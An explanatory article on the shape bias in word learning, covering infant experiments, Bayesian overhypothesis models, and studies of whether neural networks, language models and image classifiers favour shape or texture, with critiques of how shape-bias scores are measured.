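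In the test, however, the experimenter explained what the exemplar did and showed whether each of the other objects could do it too. Trained infants used this information more than untrained infants did, but they might still go by shape without a demonstration. The study also cannot show whether the names were necessary, because the untrained infants had received neither names nor demonstrations before the test.

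Infants trained in function did not grow their vocabularies faster than untrained infants. The researchers point out that the untrained infants already leaned toward shape. Everyday objects with the same function usually have similar shapes, so attending to either may help a child equally.

Some properties are harder to teach than others. In 2002, Larissa Samuelson tried to teach a material bias to children aged 15 to 20 months, using training much like that of Smith and colleagues, but failed. Zuniga-Montanez and colleagues think this is because infants meet few things whose names depend on material. But Jones and Smith taught young children to extend names by both shape and texture when an object had eyes, and by shape alone when it did not. Children can evidently learn different rules for different kinds of things, at least when their experience outside the laboratory supports them.

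### A model of learning what categories are like

The knowledge that things with the same name tend to share a shape is an *overhypothesis*, a belief about categories in general that a learner forms from many particular categories. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007) showed in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* how a learner could acquire such beliefs through statistical inference.

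An example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman helps explain the model. Suppose you empty several bags of marbles and find that some contain only black marbles and others only white ones. You then draw one black marble from a new bag. You would expect the rest of that bag to be black too, because the marbles in each earlier bag were all one color. Without having seen those bags, you could infer little from a single marble. In the model, categories correspond to bags, their members to marbles, and the members' shapes to the marbles' colors.

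For a single property, such as shape, the model has four parts:

α ~ Exponential(mean 1)

β ~ Dirichlet(1, …, 1)

θᵢ ~ Dirichlet(αβ)

yᵢ ~ Multinomial(θᵢ)

The symbol "~" means "is drawn from". In the last line, yᵢ is the number of members of category *i* with each shape, among those the learner sees. These members are drawn at random from the whole category, in which the proportions of the shapes are θᵢ. A Dirichlet distribution assigns probabilities to lists of proportions like this one. Its average, β, is how common each shape is across all categories, and α measures how mixed the categories are. If α is small, almost all members of a category have the same shape, while a large α means that every category contains roughly the same mixture of shapes. Texture and color each have their own α and β.

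The learner starts with weak expectations about α and β and infers both from the examples, along with the proportions in each category. A pair of values for α and β is an overhypothesis because the learner can use it to form expectations about new categories.

Suppose the learner has settled on values for α and β and then sees one member of a new category. If this member has the value *s* (a particular shape, for example), the probability that the next member has it too is

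P(next member has *s*) = (1 + αβₛ) / (1 + α)

where βₛ is how common *s* is across all categories. The learner behaves as if it had already seen α members of the category, of which αβₛ had the value *s*. The real example adds one to each of these numbers.

Let βₛ be 0.1 for both the exemplar's shape and its texture, so the learner gave each a probability of 10 percent before seeing the exemplar. If α is 0.1 for shape, the probability that the next dax has the same shape is 1.01/1.1, or about 0.92. If α is 10 for texture, the probability that it has the same texture is 2/11, or about 0.18. The learner has seen the shape and the texture once each, but draws a strong conclusion only about shape. This also works for a shape the learner has never seen before, because even if βₛ is almost zero, an α of 0.1 gives a probability of about 0.91.

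A simplified calculation shows how α can be learned from very few objects. Suppose there are ten equally common shapes and ten equally common textures, and the learner only has to decide whether α is 0.1 or 10 for each property. In the training by Smith and colleagues, the two objects in each category had the same shape. A match has a probability of 0.92 if α is 0.1 and 0.18 if α is 10, so each pair favors the lower value by about 5 to 1, and four pairs together favor it by about 650 to 1. The textures differed within each pair, which has a probability of 0.08 if α is 0.1 and 0.82 if α is 10. Four such pairs favor the higher value by 10,000 to 1. The full model applies the same principle to every possible value of α.

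A learner who has seen only one member of a category can't tell how much its members vary, so that category provides no information about α. Kemp and colleagues therefore predict that if a teacher can show a fixed number of objects, the best way to teach the shape bias is to show two from each of as many categories as possible. In their simulations with 64 marbles, where bags stood for categories, the model assigned the highest probability to bags being uniform when it was given two marbles from each of 32 bags.

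When Kemp and colleagues gave the model the categories that the infants had learned, the model, like the infants, preferred the shape match for both old and new categories, and slightly more strongly for the old ones. But the model does not explain why infants who heard no names failed to generalize to new objects. It requires information about which objects belong together, and it works the same way whether that information comes from names or something else.

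Kemp and colleagues suggest that a better model might give language a special role. Alternatively, the infants may not have realized that each pair of objects was meant to be a category, and the names may have helped by showing them which objects were of the same kind. This would reconcile much of the evidence for the two accounts, because children could learn the bias from names, as Smith and colleagues propose, even though what they learn is about kinds, as Bloom proposes. An experiment could test this by telling infants that two objects are of the same kind without naming them, if infants so young could understand.

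The model also differs from the four-step account on the order of learning. In Smith and colleagues' account, children learn about particular categories first and generalize across them afterward. In the model, both kinds of learning happen together, and the learner can become confident in the generalization first. For example, a learner who draws only two marbles from each of 32 bags and finds that most pairs are mixed in color can be fairly sure that bags are usually mixed, while remaining unsure about the contents of any one bag.

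Children also need more than one overhypothesis, since they extend names by shape for solid objects but not for substances. A second version of the model sorts categories into larger groups, learns a separate α and β for each group, and infers the number of groups. The prior probability that category number *i* joins a group that already has *n* members is *n*/(*i* − 1 + γ), and the prior probability that it starts a new group is γ/(*i* − 1 + γ). Kemp and colleagues set γ to 0.5. The fifth category would then join a group of two with a probability of 0.44 and start a new group with a probability of 0.11, so the prior favors few groups.

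This version of the model received two examples from each of four categories. Two of the categories each contained solid things of the same shape, and the other two each contained non-solid things of the same material. The model grouped the solid categories separately from the non-solid ones. It then extended a new solid category by shape and a new non-solid one by material, much as the two-year-olds did in Soja and colleagues' experiments.

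Kemp and colleagues describe what a rational learner could conclude from the evidence, not how a child's brain reaches that conclusion. They also give the model separate values for shape, color and texture, whereas a child has to extract these from what it sees.

### Networks that learn the bias from examples

Neural networks offer a possible mechanism. In 2005, Eliana Colunga and Linda Smith trained a small network on objects whose features were coded as strings of ones and zeros. Training strengthened connections between units that were active at the same time. After learning ten categories with 100 examples each, the network treated solid objects as similar if they had the same shape, and non-solid ones as similar if they had the same material.

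Feinman and Lake (2018), in *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, asked how few examples a network needs to develop a shape bias. Like Smith and colleagues, they used categories whose members shared a shape but not a color or texture. Their simplest network received 20 binary digits each for shape, color and texture, and learned to name the objects. To test it, they compared its internal response to a new object with its responses to a shape match, a color match and a texture match. Before training, the network chose the shape match 35 percent of the time, close to chance. After learning four categories with three examples each, it chose the shape match 80 percent of the time.

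A small convolutional network, which had to learn to detect shapes from images, chose shape 75 percent of the time after learning eight categories with six examples each. These numbers are close to the eight objects that the infants saw, but the comparison is rough because the networks went through their examples hundreds of times and the infants had also seen many other objects at home.

The convolutional network learned a color bias even more easily than a shape bias. When the names went with color instead, it chose the color match 73 percent of the time after training on just two categories with three examples each. The network can recognize a color from a single pixel, but to recognize a shape it has to combine information from across the image. A network can therefore learn the same bias as a child even if the properties it learns most easily are different from the child's.

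Gershkoff-Stowe and Smith followed eight toddlers and found that those whose shape choices increased more also learned more count nouns, with a correlation of 0.81. Feinman and Lake later also tested for this pattern in 20 networks that they trained to name shapes, colors and textures, giving shape names 60 percent of the weight to reflect the mix of words in children's early vocabularies. The corresponding correlation was 0.76. Networks of this type can therefore reproduce the pattern, but the correlations don't establish whether the bias speeds up word learning, word learning strengthens the bias, or both improve with training.

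None of these tests gives the new object a name, so they measure only similarity, and Kemp and colleagues object that similar things do not always belong to the same category. The networks show that experience with shape-based names can make shape more important to a learner, but not that the learner has a belief about what names mean.

### Why early vocabularies favor shape

Children may learn the bias from nouns for things of similar shape, but that doesn't explain why languages have so many of these nouns. *The Emergence of the Shape Bias Results from Communicative Efficiency* (Portelance, Frank and colleagues, 2021) proposes that they do because speakers often need to tell objects apart by shape. This is plausible for tools and other artifacts, because their shapes often determine what people can do with them.

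To test whether such a need could produce a vocabulary based on shape, researchers trained pairs of neural networks to develop a language. One network received a picture of an object and sent a message made of arbitrary symbols. The other received the message and four pictures, and had to pick the one that showed the same object from another angle. The objects came in ten shapes, eight colors, two materials and two sizes. In some games, the four objects differed only in shape, so a message about color was useless. The researchers varied how common these "shape games" were during training.

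When all the games used randomly chosen objects, the networks developed messages that mainly distinguished colors. As shape games became more common, the messages conveyed more about shape and less about color. Pairs that had trained with 40 percent shape games then taught new networks, which in turn taught others. The preference for shape survived if each generation continued to play as many shape games, but disappeared within 14 generations if they played only random games.

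This result suggests that a shape-based vocabulary may not last without a continuing need to talk about shape. But the alternative for these networks was color, which their visual system picked up more easily. If children notice shape more easily than these networks did, a weaker need might be enough. Portelance and colleagues also chose the number of shape games themselves and did not measure how often people need to distinguish shapes. Every object in the test had also appeared in training, so they did not test how the networks would extend a new word to a new object. The study therefore helps explain how a language might come to favor shape, but not how a child generalizes from a single dax.

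### Sequence models that learn the examples but not the rule

In *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, Cacioli (2026) asked whether a model could form the overhypothesis from text alone. He trained small language models to predict the next word in sentences such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing." "Mundi" stands for a shape, "zeppo" for a color and "frell" for a texture. In the main condition, the models learned about 32 kinds of object. Every blicket had the same shape, but the colors and textures varied. When Cacioli applied a version of Kemp and colleagues' model to these sentences, it inferred an α of 0.005 for the regular property, which shows that the sentences contained evidence for the overhypothesis.

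Across the study, Cacioli trained 120 models with 3.4 million to 25.6 million adjustable weights. In the main condition, the models always preferred the correct shape word over an incorrect one for nouns they had learned, but did so only 51 to 52 percent of the time for new nouns. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Cacioli concludes that the models memorized the examples without learning the general rule.

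But this test cannot support that conclusion on its own. The models had to choose which of two shapes went with a new noun without seeing any example of the new category. Knowing that all zulls share a shape does not reveal which shape it is. The overhypothesis model would also have had to guess, based only on how common each shape is overall.

A follow-up test is closer to the task children do. Cacioli first gave the models a sentence describing one zull and then asked about the shape of a zull. The average rank of the correct shape word in the models' predictions improved from 5.65 to 4.28. It improved almost as much, to 4.33, when he asked about a different new noun, so the models seemed to be repeating a word they had just seen rather than learning what "zull" means.

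Even this comparison has a problem, because training had never adjusted the numbers that represent the new nouns, and the models' internal responses to them were nearly identical. A model that can't distinguish "zull" from another new noun would apply the example to both, whether or not it had formed the overhypothesis. The small size of the improvement is more informative, because a learner that expected all members of a category to share a shape should have put the zull's shape at or near the top of its predictions. These models either had not learned that expectation or could not apply it to an example in the prompt.

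In another of Cacioli's tests, some models read about two groups of categories, one in which shape was the stable property and one in which texture was. The models answered questions about the second group correctly at least 98 percent of the time when the question used a familiar sentence pattern, but less than a quarter of the time when it gave only the noun. They had apparently learned to rely on the sentence pattern more than on the noun.

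Cacioli acknowledges that such repetitive sentences may have encouraged this shortcut, and that more varied text might lead to a different result. He also points to work by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, whose network generalized more like people after training on many small learning problems, each with its own rules. That training rewards a model for learning from a few examples, whereas Cacioli's models could predict most of their text from which words usually go together.

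## What image-recognition networks favor: shape, texture or color

The networks that Feinman and Lake trained came to favor shape because the researchers had built categories whose members shared a shape. Most image-recognition networks learn from ordinary photographs that nobody selected with shape in mind. The usual training set is ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, many of them as specific as a breed of dog. In 2017, researchers found that networks trained on ImageNet favored shape, much as children do. A year later, another group found that such networks favored texture, while people favored shape. The two groups had compared shape with different features and tested their networks in different ways.

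### The 2017 test: shape against color

In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Ritter, Barrett and colleagues gave a version of the children's task to Inception, a convolutional network that had learned to classify ImageNet photographs. Linda Smith supplied pictures of objects from her laboratory's shape-bias experiments. The pictures came in ten sets of three: an exemplar, an object of the same shape in another color, and an object of the same color in another shape. The researchers used each set with five backgrounds, which made 50 trials. They also put together 30 sets of photographs from the web, choosing exemplars unlikely to appear in ImageNet. In one of these sets, the exemplar was a silver tuning fork, the shape match was a black tuning fork, and the color match was a silver guitar capo.

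The exemplar received the label of whichever of the two matches was closer to it in the network's internal representation. Inception matched the exemplar by shape in 68 percent of trials with the laboratory objects and 97 percent with the web photographs, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

Similarity alone decides the outcome of this procedure, so the labels make no difference. Ritter and colleagues therefore also tested *matching networks*, which learn to label a new picture after seeing one labeled example of each category. During training, the labels moved to different categories after every update, so a matching network had to work out what each label meant from the examples instead of memorizing it, which is closer to learning a word. The matching network chose shape in 70 percent of trials with the laboratory objects and in all the trials with web photographs. However,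 each matching network received its input from an Inception network, and across 45 matching networks, the preference for shape closely followed that of the Inception network supplying the input. Learning to use labels seems to have added little to a preference that was already in the visual representation.

A network's weights start as random numbers set by a number called the seed. The researchers trained 15 Inception networks that differed only in their seeds. In trials with the laboratory objects, the networks chose shape 63 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points between networks. If such scores follow a bell curve, about one network in twenty would score below 53 or above 73 percent. Yet all 15 were almost equally accurate at recognizing ordinary photographs, and accuracy did not reliably predict how much a network favored shape.

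Ritter and colleagues were surprised by how much the networks varied. But 4.9 points is only two or three trials out of 50, and those trials involved only ten sets of objects. Each network's preference also fluctuated during training, so some of the difference between seeds may come from when training stopped. Still, a researcher who tests one network cannot assume that another with the same design, training data and accuracy would make the same choices.

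### The 2018 test: shape against texture

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, set shape against texture instead of color. They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin, from the same 16 familiar categories. They then made 1,280 new pictures using *style transfer*, a technique that redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another. They excluded 80 of these from the analysis because the shape and texture came from the same category. The other 1,200 were cue-conflict images, which combined the shape of one category with the texture of another.

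Ten people and four convolutional networks classified these pictures. Each person saw a picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then had a second and a half to click one of 16 category icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture, and told people there was no right or wrong answer. The researchers converted the networks' 1,000 ImageNet categories into the same 16, so "tabby cat", for example, counted as "cat".

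One of the pictures has the shape of a cat and the texture of elephant skin. Given the original photograph of the cat, ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, assigned "tabby cat" a probability of 71.1 percent. For the combined picture, it assigned 63.9 percent to "Indian elephant", 26.4 percent to "indri" (a kind of lemur) and 9.6 percent to "black swan". That left about 0.1 percent for all other categories, including every kind of cat. In the shape-bias score, nₛ / (nₛ + nₜ), where nₛ and nₜ are the numbers of shape and texture answers, the answer "elephant" adds one to nₜ. The score leaves out answers that match neither the shape nor the texture, such as "bird" for this picture.

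People scored 95.9 percent, while the four networks scored 17.2 percent (VGG-16), 22.1 percent (ResNet-50), 31.2 percent (GoogLeNet) and 42.9 percent (AlexNet). The researchers used only objects and textures that all four networks classified correctly when shown separately, so a failure to recognize the shapes does not fully explain the networks' preference for texture. A network trained on Open Images, another large collection, showed a similar preference, so the preference was not peculiar to ImageNet.

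Children give much the same answers as adults in this test. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, showed up to 240 of the cue-conflict images to each of 52 children and adolescents aged 4 to 15, who pointed to icons on a printed sheet. At every age, they scored between about 88 and 97 percent, higher than even the networks with the most training data. Comparing networks with children in one case and adults in the other therefore does not explain the contrast between the 2017 and 2018 findings.

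To check whether people chose shape only because the icons showed shapes, Geirhos and colleagues asked ten more people to ignore the shapes and click on the texture category. These people still gave many shape answers. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) later analyzed the same data in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* and found that these people identified the texture correctly in only 14.2 percent of pictures, where guessing would give 6.25 percent. Yet other participants had recognized nearly all the textures when they saw them alone. Either the conflicting shape made the texture hard for people to use, or style transfer had made it hard to recognize. In both cases, the score of 95.9 percent measures both what people preferred and what they could make out in a brief glimpse.

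### Which differences between the tests matter

The two tests differ in at least four ways, any of which might explain the opposite results.

| | Ritter and colleagues | Geirhos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Unlikely to be in the training data | From 16 familiar categories |
| Rival to shape | Color | Texture |
| Network's task | Find which of two pictures is more similar to the exemplar | Label a single picture |
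| Where the rival property appears | On the object | On the object and all over the background |
| Choices by shape | 68 and 97 percent | 17 to 43 percent |

The pictures shown to networks differ from the objects shown to children in their backgrounds. Style transfer covers the whole picture with the new texture, so the elephant skin continues past the edge of the cat. When a child sees a fuzzy dax on a table, only the dax is fuzzy.

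Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, changed the 2018 test step by step to make it more like the test for children. First, they replaced labeling with a choice between two matches. The exemplar was one of the cue-conflict images, the shape match shared only its shape, and the texture match shared only its texture. As in 2017, the network's choice was the match closer to the exemplar in its internal representation. With this change alone, ResNet-50 chose the shape match in only 2 percent of trials, even less often than it had gone by shape when labeling the pictures.

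Next, they faded the background texture to white in six steps, leaving the texture on the object. Every network chose shape more often as the background faded. With a completely white background, ResNet-50 chose shape slightly more often than texture. Two vision transformers chose shape in 70 to 80 percent of trials, as did a convolutional network trained without labels on head-camera video of what one child saw between the ages of 6 and 32 months. Another ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet photographs without their labels, chose shape almost every time.

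The researchers found a very similar pattern when they returned to the original labeling procedure and varied the background again. The change was therefore due to the background, not the switch from labeling to similarity.

Even an untrained ResNet-50, with random weights, favored shape quite strongly. The shape match covered exactly the same part of the picture as the exemplar, so a network could rate the two as similar simply because their pixels overlapped. In a second experiment, Tartaglini and colleagues put the objects in random positions and varied their size. The networks' preferences differed more, but all of them still chose shape more often than texture. When the objects were in the center, the networks also favored shape more strongly if the objects were small, perhaps because a small object shows less of its texture.

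The third experiment was the most like the children's task. It combined 16 simple shapes and 16 textures that did not come from the networks' training categories, all on white backgrounds. The networks chose shape less often than with familiar categories. All of them favored shape when the objects were small and centered, but some favored texture when the objects were large. With objects in random positions, the untrained ResNet-50 was close to chance, and three trained networks, including the ordinary ResNet-50, chose shape more often than untrained networks of the same design. Training on photographs had therefore given these three networks some tendency to favor shape, even with unfamiliar objects.

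Clearing the background moved the result strongly toward shape, and using unfamiliar objects moved it part of the way back. Unfamiliar objects therefore cannot explain why the 2017 networks favored shape. The explanation could be that the alternative to shape was color rather than texture, but Tartaglini and colleagues did not test color. The 2017 and 2022 experiments also used different networks and objects, so comparing their percentages cannot show how much more readily networks favor shape over color than over texture.

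Removing the background does not always make networks prefer shape either. In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues cut texture pictures into the outlines of objects and placed them on white. The networks still favored texture, though less than before. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest they did so because filling an outline erases everything inside it, such as a cat's eyes, and can add recognizable parts of something else, as with the "bottle" texture, which is a picture of many bottles. In Tartaglini and colleagues' own pictures, style transfer had kept some of the lines inside the object.

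These experiments show that networks don't simply prefer texture, but networks still differ from people, who go by shape even when texture fills the background. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that the icons might have encouraged people to do this, or that networks have trouble telling an object apart from its background. The second explanation fits their results well, since the networks improved when the researchers separated the object from the background for them. It would also mean that the difference is partly in seeing rather than generalizing, because a learner that can't find an object can't extend its name by shape.

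### Where the preference for texture comes from

A network might favor texture because its design makes shape hard to learn, or because its training makes texture useful. Texture is useful on ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues report results for a network that processes a photograph as separate patches, each 9 pixels by 9, without using their arrangement. Its top five predictions included the correct category for 70.0 percent of photographs, compared with 92.9 percent for an ordinary ResNet-50. When such small patches work this well, training does little to make a network learn overall shape. Many of ImageNet's categories may also push a network toward texture, since dog breeds with similar shapes can differ in their coats.

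Hermann and colleagues tested the first possibility by training networks from scratch on pictures with conflicting cues. They trained some networks to classify the pictures by shape and others by texture. One set of pictures was the cue-conflict images. Another showed large letters made of small copies of a different letter, such as an H made of S's, with the large letter counting as the shape and the small ones as the texture. ResNet-50 and AlexNet learned to classify by shape at least as easily as by texture. With the letters, AlexNet needed less data and less training to learn shape than texture. Convolutional networks can therefore learn shape when the task requires it, but the usual training on ImageNet does not require it.

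Part of the reason is how engineers prepare the photographs. During training, they usually cut a random piece out of each photograph, from 8 to 100 percent of its area, and enlarge it. This gives the network more variety to learn from, but a small piece of a cat photograph may show only fur. When Hermann and colleagues always used the center of the photograph instead, the shape-bias score rose in all four networks they tested. ResNet-50's score, for example, went from 19.5 to 28.4 percent, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.6 to 70.7 percent.

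Another part is how consistent the photographs are. Most show their subjects in good light, so surface details are a dependable clue. The researchers made these details less dependable by randomly distorting the colors, blurring the pictures and adding noise. The table shows the results for ResNet-50 as percentages, and each row includes the changes above it.

| Training | Shape-bias score | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy on ImageNet |
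|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5 | 11.7 | 48.4 | 76.6 |
| Distorted colors | 25.8 | 15.3 | 44.2 | 76.9 |
| Blur and noise | 36.1 | 20.1 | 35.5 | 75.9 |
| Crops of at least 64 percent of the area | 48.7 | 29.1 | 30.7 | 73.5 |
| More frequent distortion | 55.2 | 33.3 | 27.1 | 72.0 |
| Three times as much training | 62.2 | 38.3 | 23.3 | 71.1 |

The score also leaves out many answers. In the first row, ResNet-50 gave the shape category for 11.7 percent of the cue-conflict images and the texture category for 48.4 percent, so its score is 11.7/60.1, or 19.5 percent. Its answers to the remaining 40 percent of the images matched neither and do not count. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) point out in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* that a score can also rise merely because a network gets worse at texture. Here the share of shape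 answers more than tripled, so the rise was not due only to worse texture recognition.

By the end, the network classified most of the pictures that counted toward the score by shape, with no change to its design. But it was still well below the human score, and its accuracy on ordinary photographs had fallen by more than five points. For an engineer, then, relying on texture is not simply a mistake, because it helps with the photographs on which most networks are trained and judged.

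The training objective, or the task a network is trained to do, mattered less. Hermann and colleagues compared networks that learned from ImageNet's labels with networks that learned from the pictures alone, for example by working out how far a picture had been rotated. The networks based on ResNet-50 that learned without labels scored between 14.4 and 37.0 percent, compared with 21.9 percent for standard training with labels. The highest score came from SimCLR, a method that trains a network to match differently altered copies of the same photograph. Its alterations include color distortion and blur, and a network that learned from labels with the same alterations scored 40.4 percent. The alterations therefore probably explain most of SimCLR's advantage, rather than the absence of labels.

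Changing the network's design also had modest effects. CORnet-S, a network built to resemble the visual system of primates, scored 20.3 percent, about the same as ResNet-50. Replacing ResNet-50's convolutions with attention limited to small neighborhoods of the picture lowered the score from 23.2 to 20.2 percent. The study did not include vision transformers, which use attention across the whole picture, but Tartaglini and colleagues cite other work that found less texture bias in them than in convolutional networks.

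A network that classifies images by texture may still contain information about shape. To test this, Hermann and colleagues froze the weights of networks trained on ImageNet and trained a simple classifier to identify the shape or the texture of a cue-conflict image from the network's internal response. With 16 categories, guessing would be right 6.25 percent of the time. Using AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the classifier identified the shape in 77.9 percent of images and the texture in 65.6 percent. Using a late layer of ResNet-50, it identified the shape in 66.2 percent and the texture in 80.9 percent. Both networks lost some of the shape information in the layers that followed. So when ResNet-50 labels the cat an elephant, its internal response may well contain information about the cat's shape that doesn't determine the label.

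These findings are several years old, but in October 2026 *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* reported that networks with standard training still relied mostly on texture when classifying a new set of cue-conflict images. It also reported that using language to guide their training made them rely more on shape.

### Learning the same categories as children

All these networks had already learned from many photographs when researchers tested them. Qiu and Leong (2026), in *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, instead compared how children and a network learn new categories from a few examples. They tested 24 children aged five to seven over video calls, and trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, with 20 different seeds.

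Each child learned six categories with invented names such as "modi". Some categories depended on an object's shape, some on its size, and some on its surface pattern, which could be plain, dotted or striped. For each category, the child saw six pairs of objects for six seconds each. For one, three or all six of the pairs, the experimenter said either that both objects were modis or that only one was. For the other pairs, the experimenter just said "Look at these!" The child then saw twelve new objects, six of which were modis, and had to say which ones.

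The researchers also varied how easy the pairs were to compare. In *high-alignment* pairs, a modi and a non-modi differed only in the property that defined the category, while two modis differed in color. In *low-alignment* pairs, a modi and a non-modi also differed in other ways, and two modis had the same color, which made the defining property harder to see. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when only one of the six pairs was labeled.

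| Property that defined the category | Children, high alignment | Network, high alignment | Children, low alignment | Network, low alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 100 | 53 | 79 | 60 |
| Pattern | 100 | 68 | 81 | 72 |
| Size | 69 | 91 | 56 | 100 |

Size was hardest for the children but easiest for the network, which did worst on shape. More labels did not reliably help the children. They helped the network learn shape, but only with high-alignment pairs. Its accuracy on shape rose to 80 percent when all six of those pairs were labeled, but stayed at 60 percent with low-alignment pairs. Low alignment reliably reduced the children's accuracy for size and pattern but not for shape.

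This experiment measured how easily each learner found the one property that the examples pointed to, whereas the novel noun generalization task measures a preference between properties. The children learned pattern as well as shape when the pairs were easy to compare, so a child who extends "dax" by shape may still be able to use pattern. The network had difficulty with shape, but it had only six pairs to learn from. Hermann and colleagues' networks, which learned shape as easily as texture, had hundreds or thousands of pictures. A network may therefore be able to learn shape from many examples but struggle to do so from a few.

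The comparison was not quite equal. For the pairs without labels, the network was told whether the two objects belonged to the same category, but the children were not. The scoring also differed. The children's score was the share of the six modis they identified, so a child who called everything a modi would have scored 100 percent. The network's score covered every picture. There were 18 combinations of property, labels and alignment, so each of the children's figures is based on about eight of them. The reversal between shape and size is so large that these problems probably do not explain it, but they make the exact percentages less dependable. Qiu and Leong leave open whether a network would learn shape more easily if it had already learned from other pictures, as the children had.

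## What a shape-bias score does and does not measure

A shape-bias score measures a model's preference for shape over texture when the two conflict. Researchers have also used "shape bias" to mean relying on shape for accuracy and being able to perceive an object's overall shape, but the score measures neither of these. ResNet-50, for example, labels a cat with elephant skin "elephant", yet it might still recognize ordinary cats without the texture of their fur, because nothing in an ordinary photograph contradicts the shape. And a network that answers "cat" might have found only an ear or an eye, without registering how the parts of the animal fit together.

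### Removing a cue instead of opposing it

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that cue-conflict images are a poor guide to what a network needs. The "texture" in these images often includes color and bits of contour from its source object. Like Tartaglini and colleagues, Burgert and Stoll's team also objected to the textured backgrounds and the icons that people clicked on.

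Burgert and colleagues measured reliance directly by removing one kind of information at a time from 800 photographs, 50 from each of 16 categories. They disrupted the overall shape by cutting each photograph into a grid of 9 squares and shuffling them. Shuffling a grid of 36 squares also broke up the shapes of parts, which they call local shape. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed color by turning the photographs gray.

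Twenty people saw the pictures as briefly as in the original experiment, but instead of clicking on icons they chose from an alphabetical list of category names or said that the picture was not clear. No one saw two versions of the same photograph. The researchers gave the same pictures to the networks and calculated

relative accuracy = accuracy on altered pictures / accuracy on originals

The table gives relative accuracy in percent. CLIP is a model that learned to match pictures with their captions.

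| | 9 shuffled squares | 36 shuffled squares | Texture smoothed | Color removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The standard ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy when the filter reduced texture, but almost three quarters when the photographs were cut into 36 pieces. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, not texture. This reliance depends on training and not only on the network's design, since a newer training method more than doubled ResNet-50's accuracy on the 36-piece photographs. CLIP came closest to people of all the networks tested on every alteration except the removal of color, where it was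 closest only among the networks in the table.

"Local shape" in this experiment means features, such as a wheel or a face, that survive in a ninth of the picture but not in a thirty-sixth. It differs from the shape that a child matches when choosing a dax. When only the larger arrangement was removed, the standard network kept 83 percent of its accuracy and people kept nearly all of theirs. People can perceive overall shape, but they hardly needed it to recognize these photographs.

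The choice of photographs also matters. Most were the ones that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, and the categories were broad. When Burgert and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on all 1,000 ImageNet categories, it kept an average of only 62 percent of its accuracy with reduced texture and 24 percent without local shape. Removing local shape still reduced accuracy more, but texture evidently matters more when a network has to distinguish many similar categories than when the categories are broad.

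### Removing equal amounts of shape and texture

Researchers can conclude that a network relies more on shape than on texture only if they remove comparable amounts of each. Burgert and colleagues used fine detail to measure texture and edges to measure shape. Their filter left 52 percent of the measured texture, while shuffling 36 squares left only 18 percent of the measured shape. Shuffling may therefore have reduced accuracy more only because it did more damage. The researchers acknowledge that shuffling also creates false edges where unrelated squares meet.

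Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put the two kinds of damage on one scale. Simple measures of edges are not enough for this, because moving a whole picture five pixels sideways lowers them sharply without changing the object. Jiang and colleagues instead measured how much harder an alteration makes it to tell the categories apart. They described each picture by a fixed set of features, such as the amount of fine and coarse detail in each region, and calculated

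J = spread between categories / spread within categories

damage = 1 − J(altered pictures) / J(original pictures)

If J fell from 2 to 1.5, for example, the damage would be 0.25. The researchers then compared blurring, which reduces texture, with warping, which distorts shape, at similar levels of damage. All five convolutional networks they tested, including ResNet-50, lost more accuracy from blurring. This suggests that the networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues concluded.

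The new result is also inconclusive. Blurring softens outlines as well as surfaces. In Burgert and colleagues' measurements, a blur preserved 66 percent of the shape, while the filter they chose preserved 80 percent. Warping, unlike shuffling, keeps neighboring parts of an object connected. The damage scale also depends on which features the researchers use to describe the pictures, and a network or a person may use others. Jiang and colleagues accept that their conclusion is limited to these alterations, networks and features.

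There may be no neutral way to decide how much blur equals how much warping, and if so, there is no single answer to which cue a network relies on more. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing different learners on the same altered pictures, and these comparisons are more dependable than either ranking of shape against texture. The standard ResNet-50 lost more accuracy than people under every alteration in the table, and Jiang and colleagues found that vision transformers generally kept more of their accuracy than convolutional networks under both blurring and strong warping.

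### Cues that people cannot recognize

A choice between two cues reveals a preference only if the learner can recognize both. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in cue-conflict images. The participants named the correct shape 78 percent of the time and the correct texture only 42 percent. They also agreed with each other less about texture than about shape. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture.

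Style transfer gives researchers little control over the balance between shape and texture. In one image, elephant skin covers a keyboard so thoroughly that the keyboard is unrecognizable. In another, the texture of a clock hides the shape of a bear. A network that answers "elephant" or "clock" for these images may have named the texture because the shape was unrecognizable.

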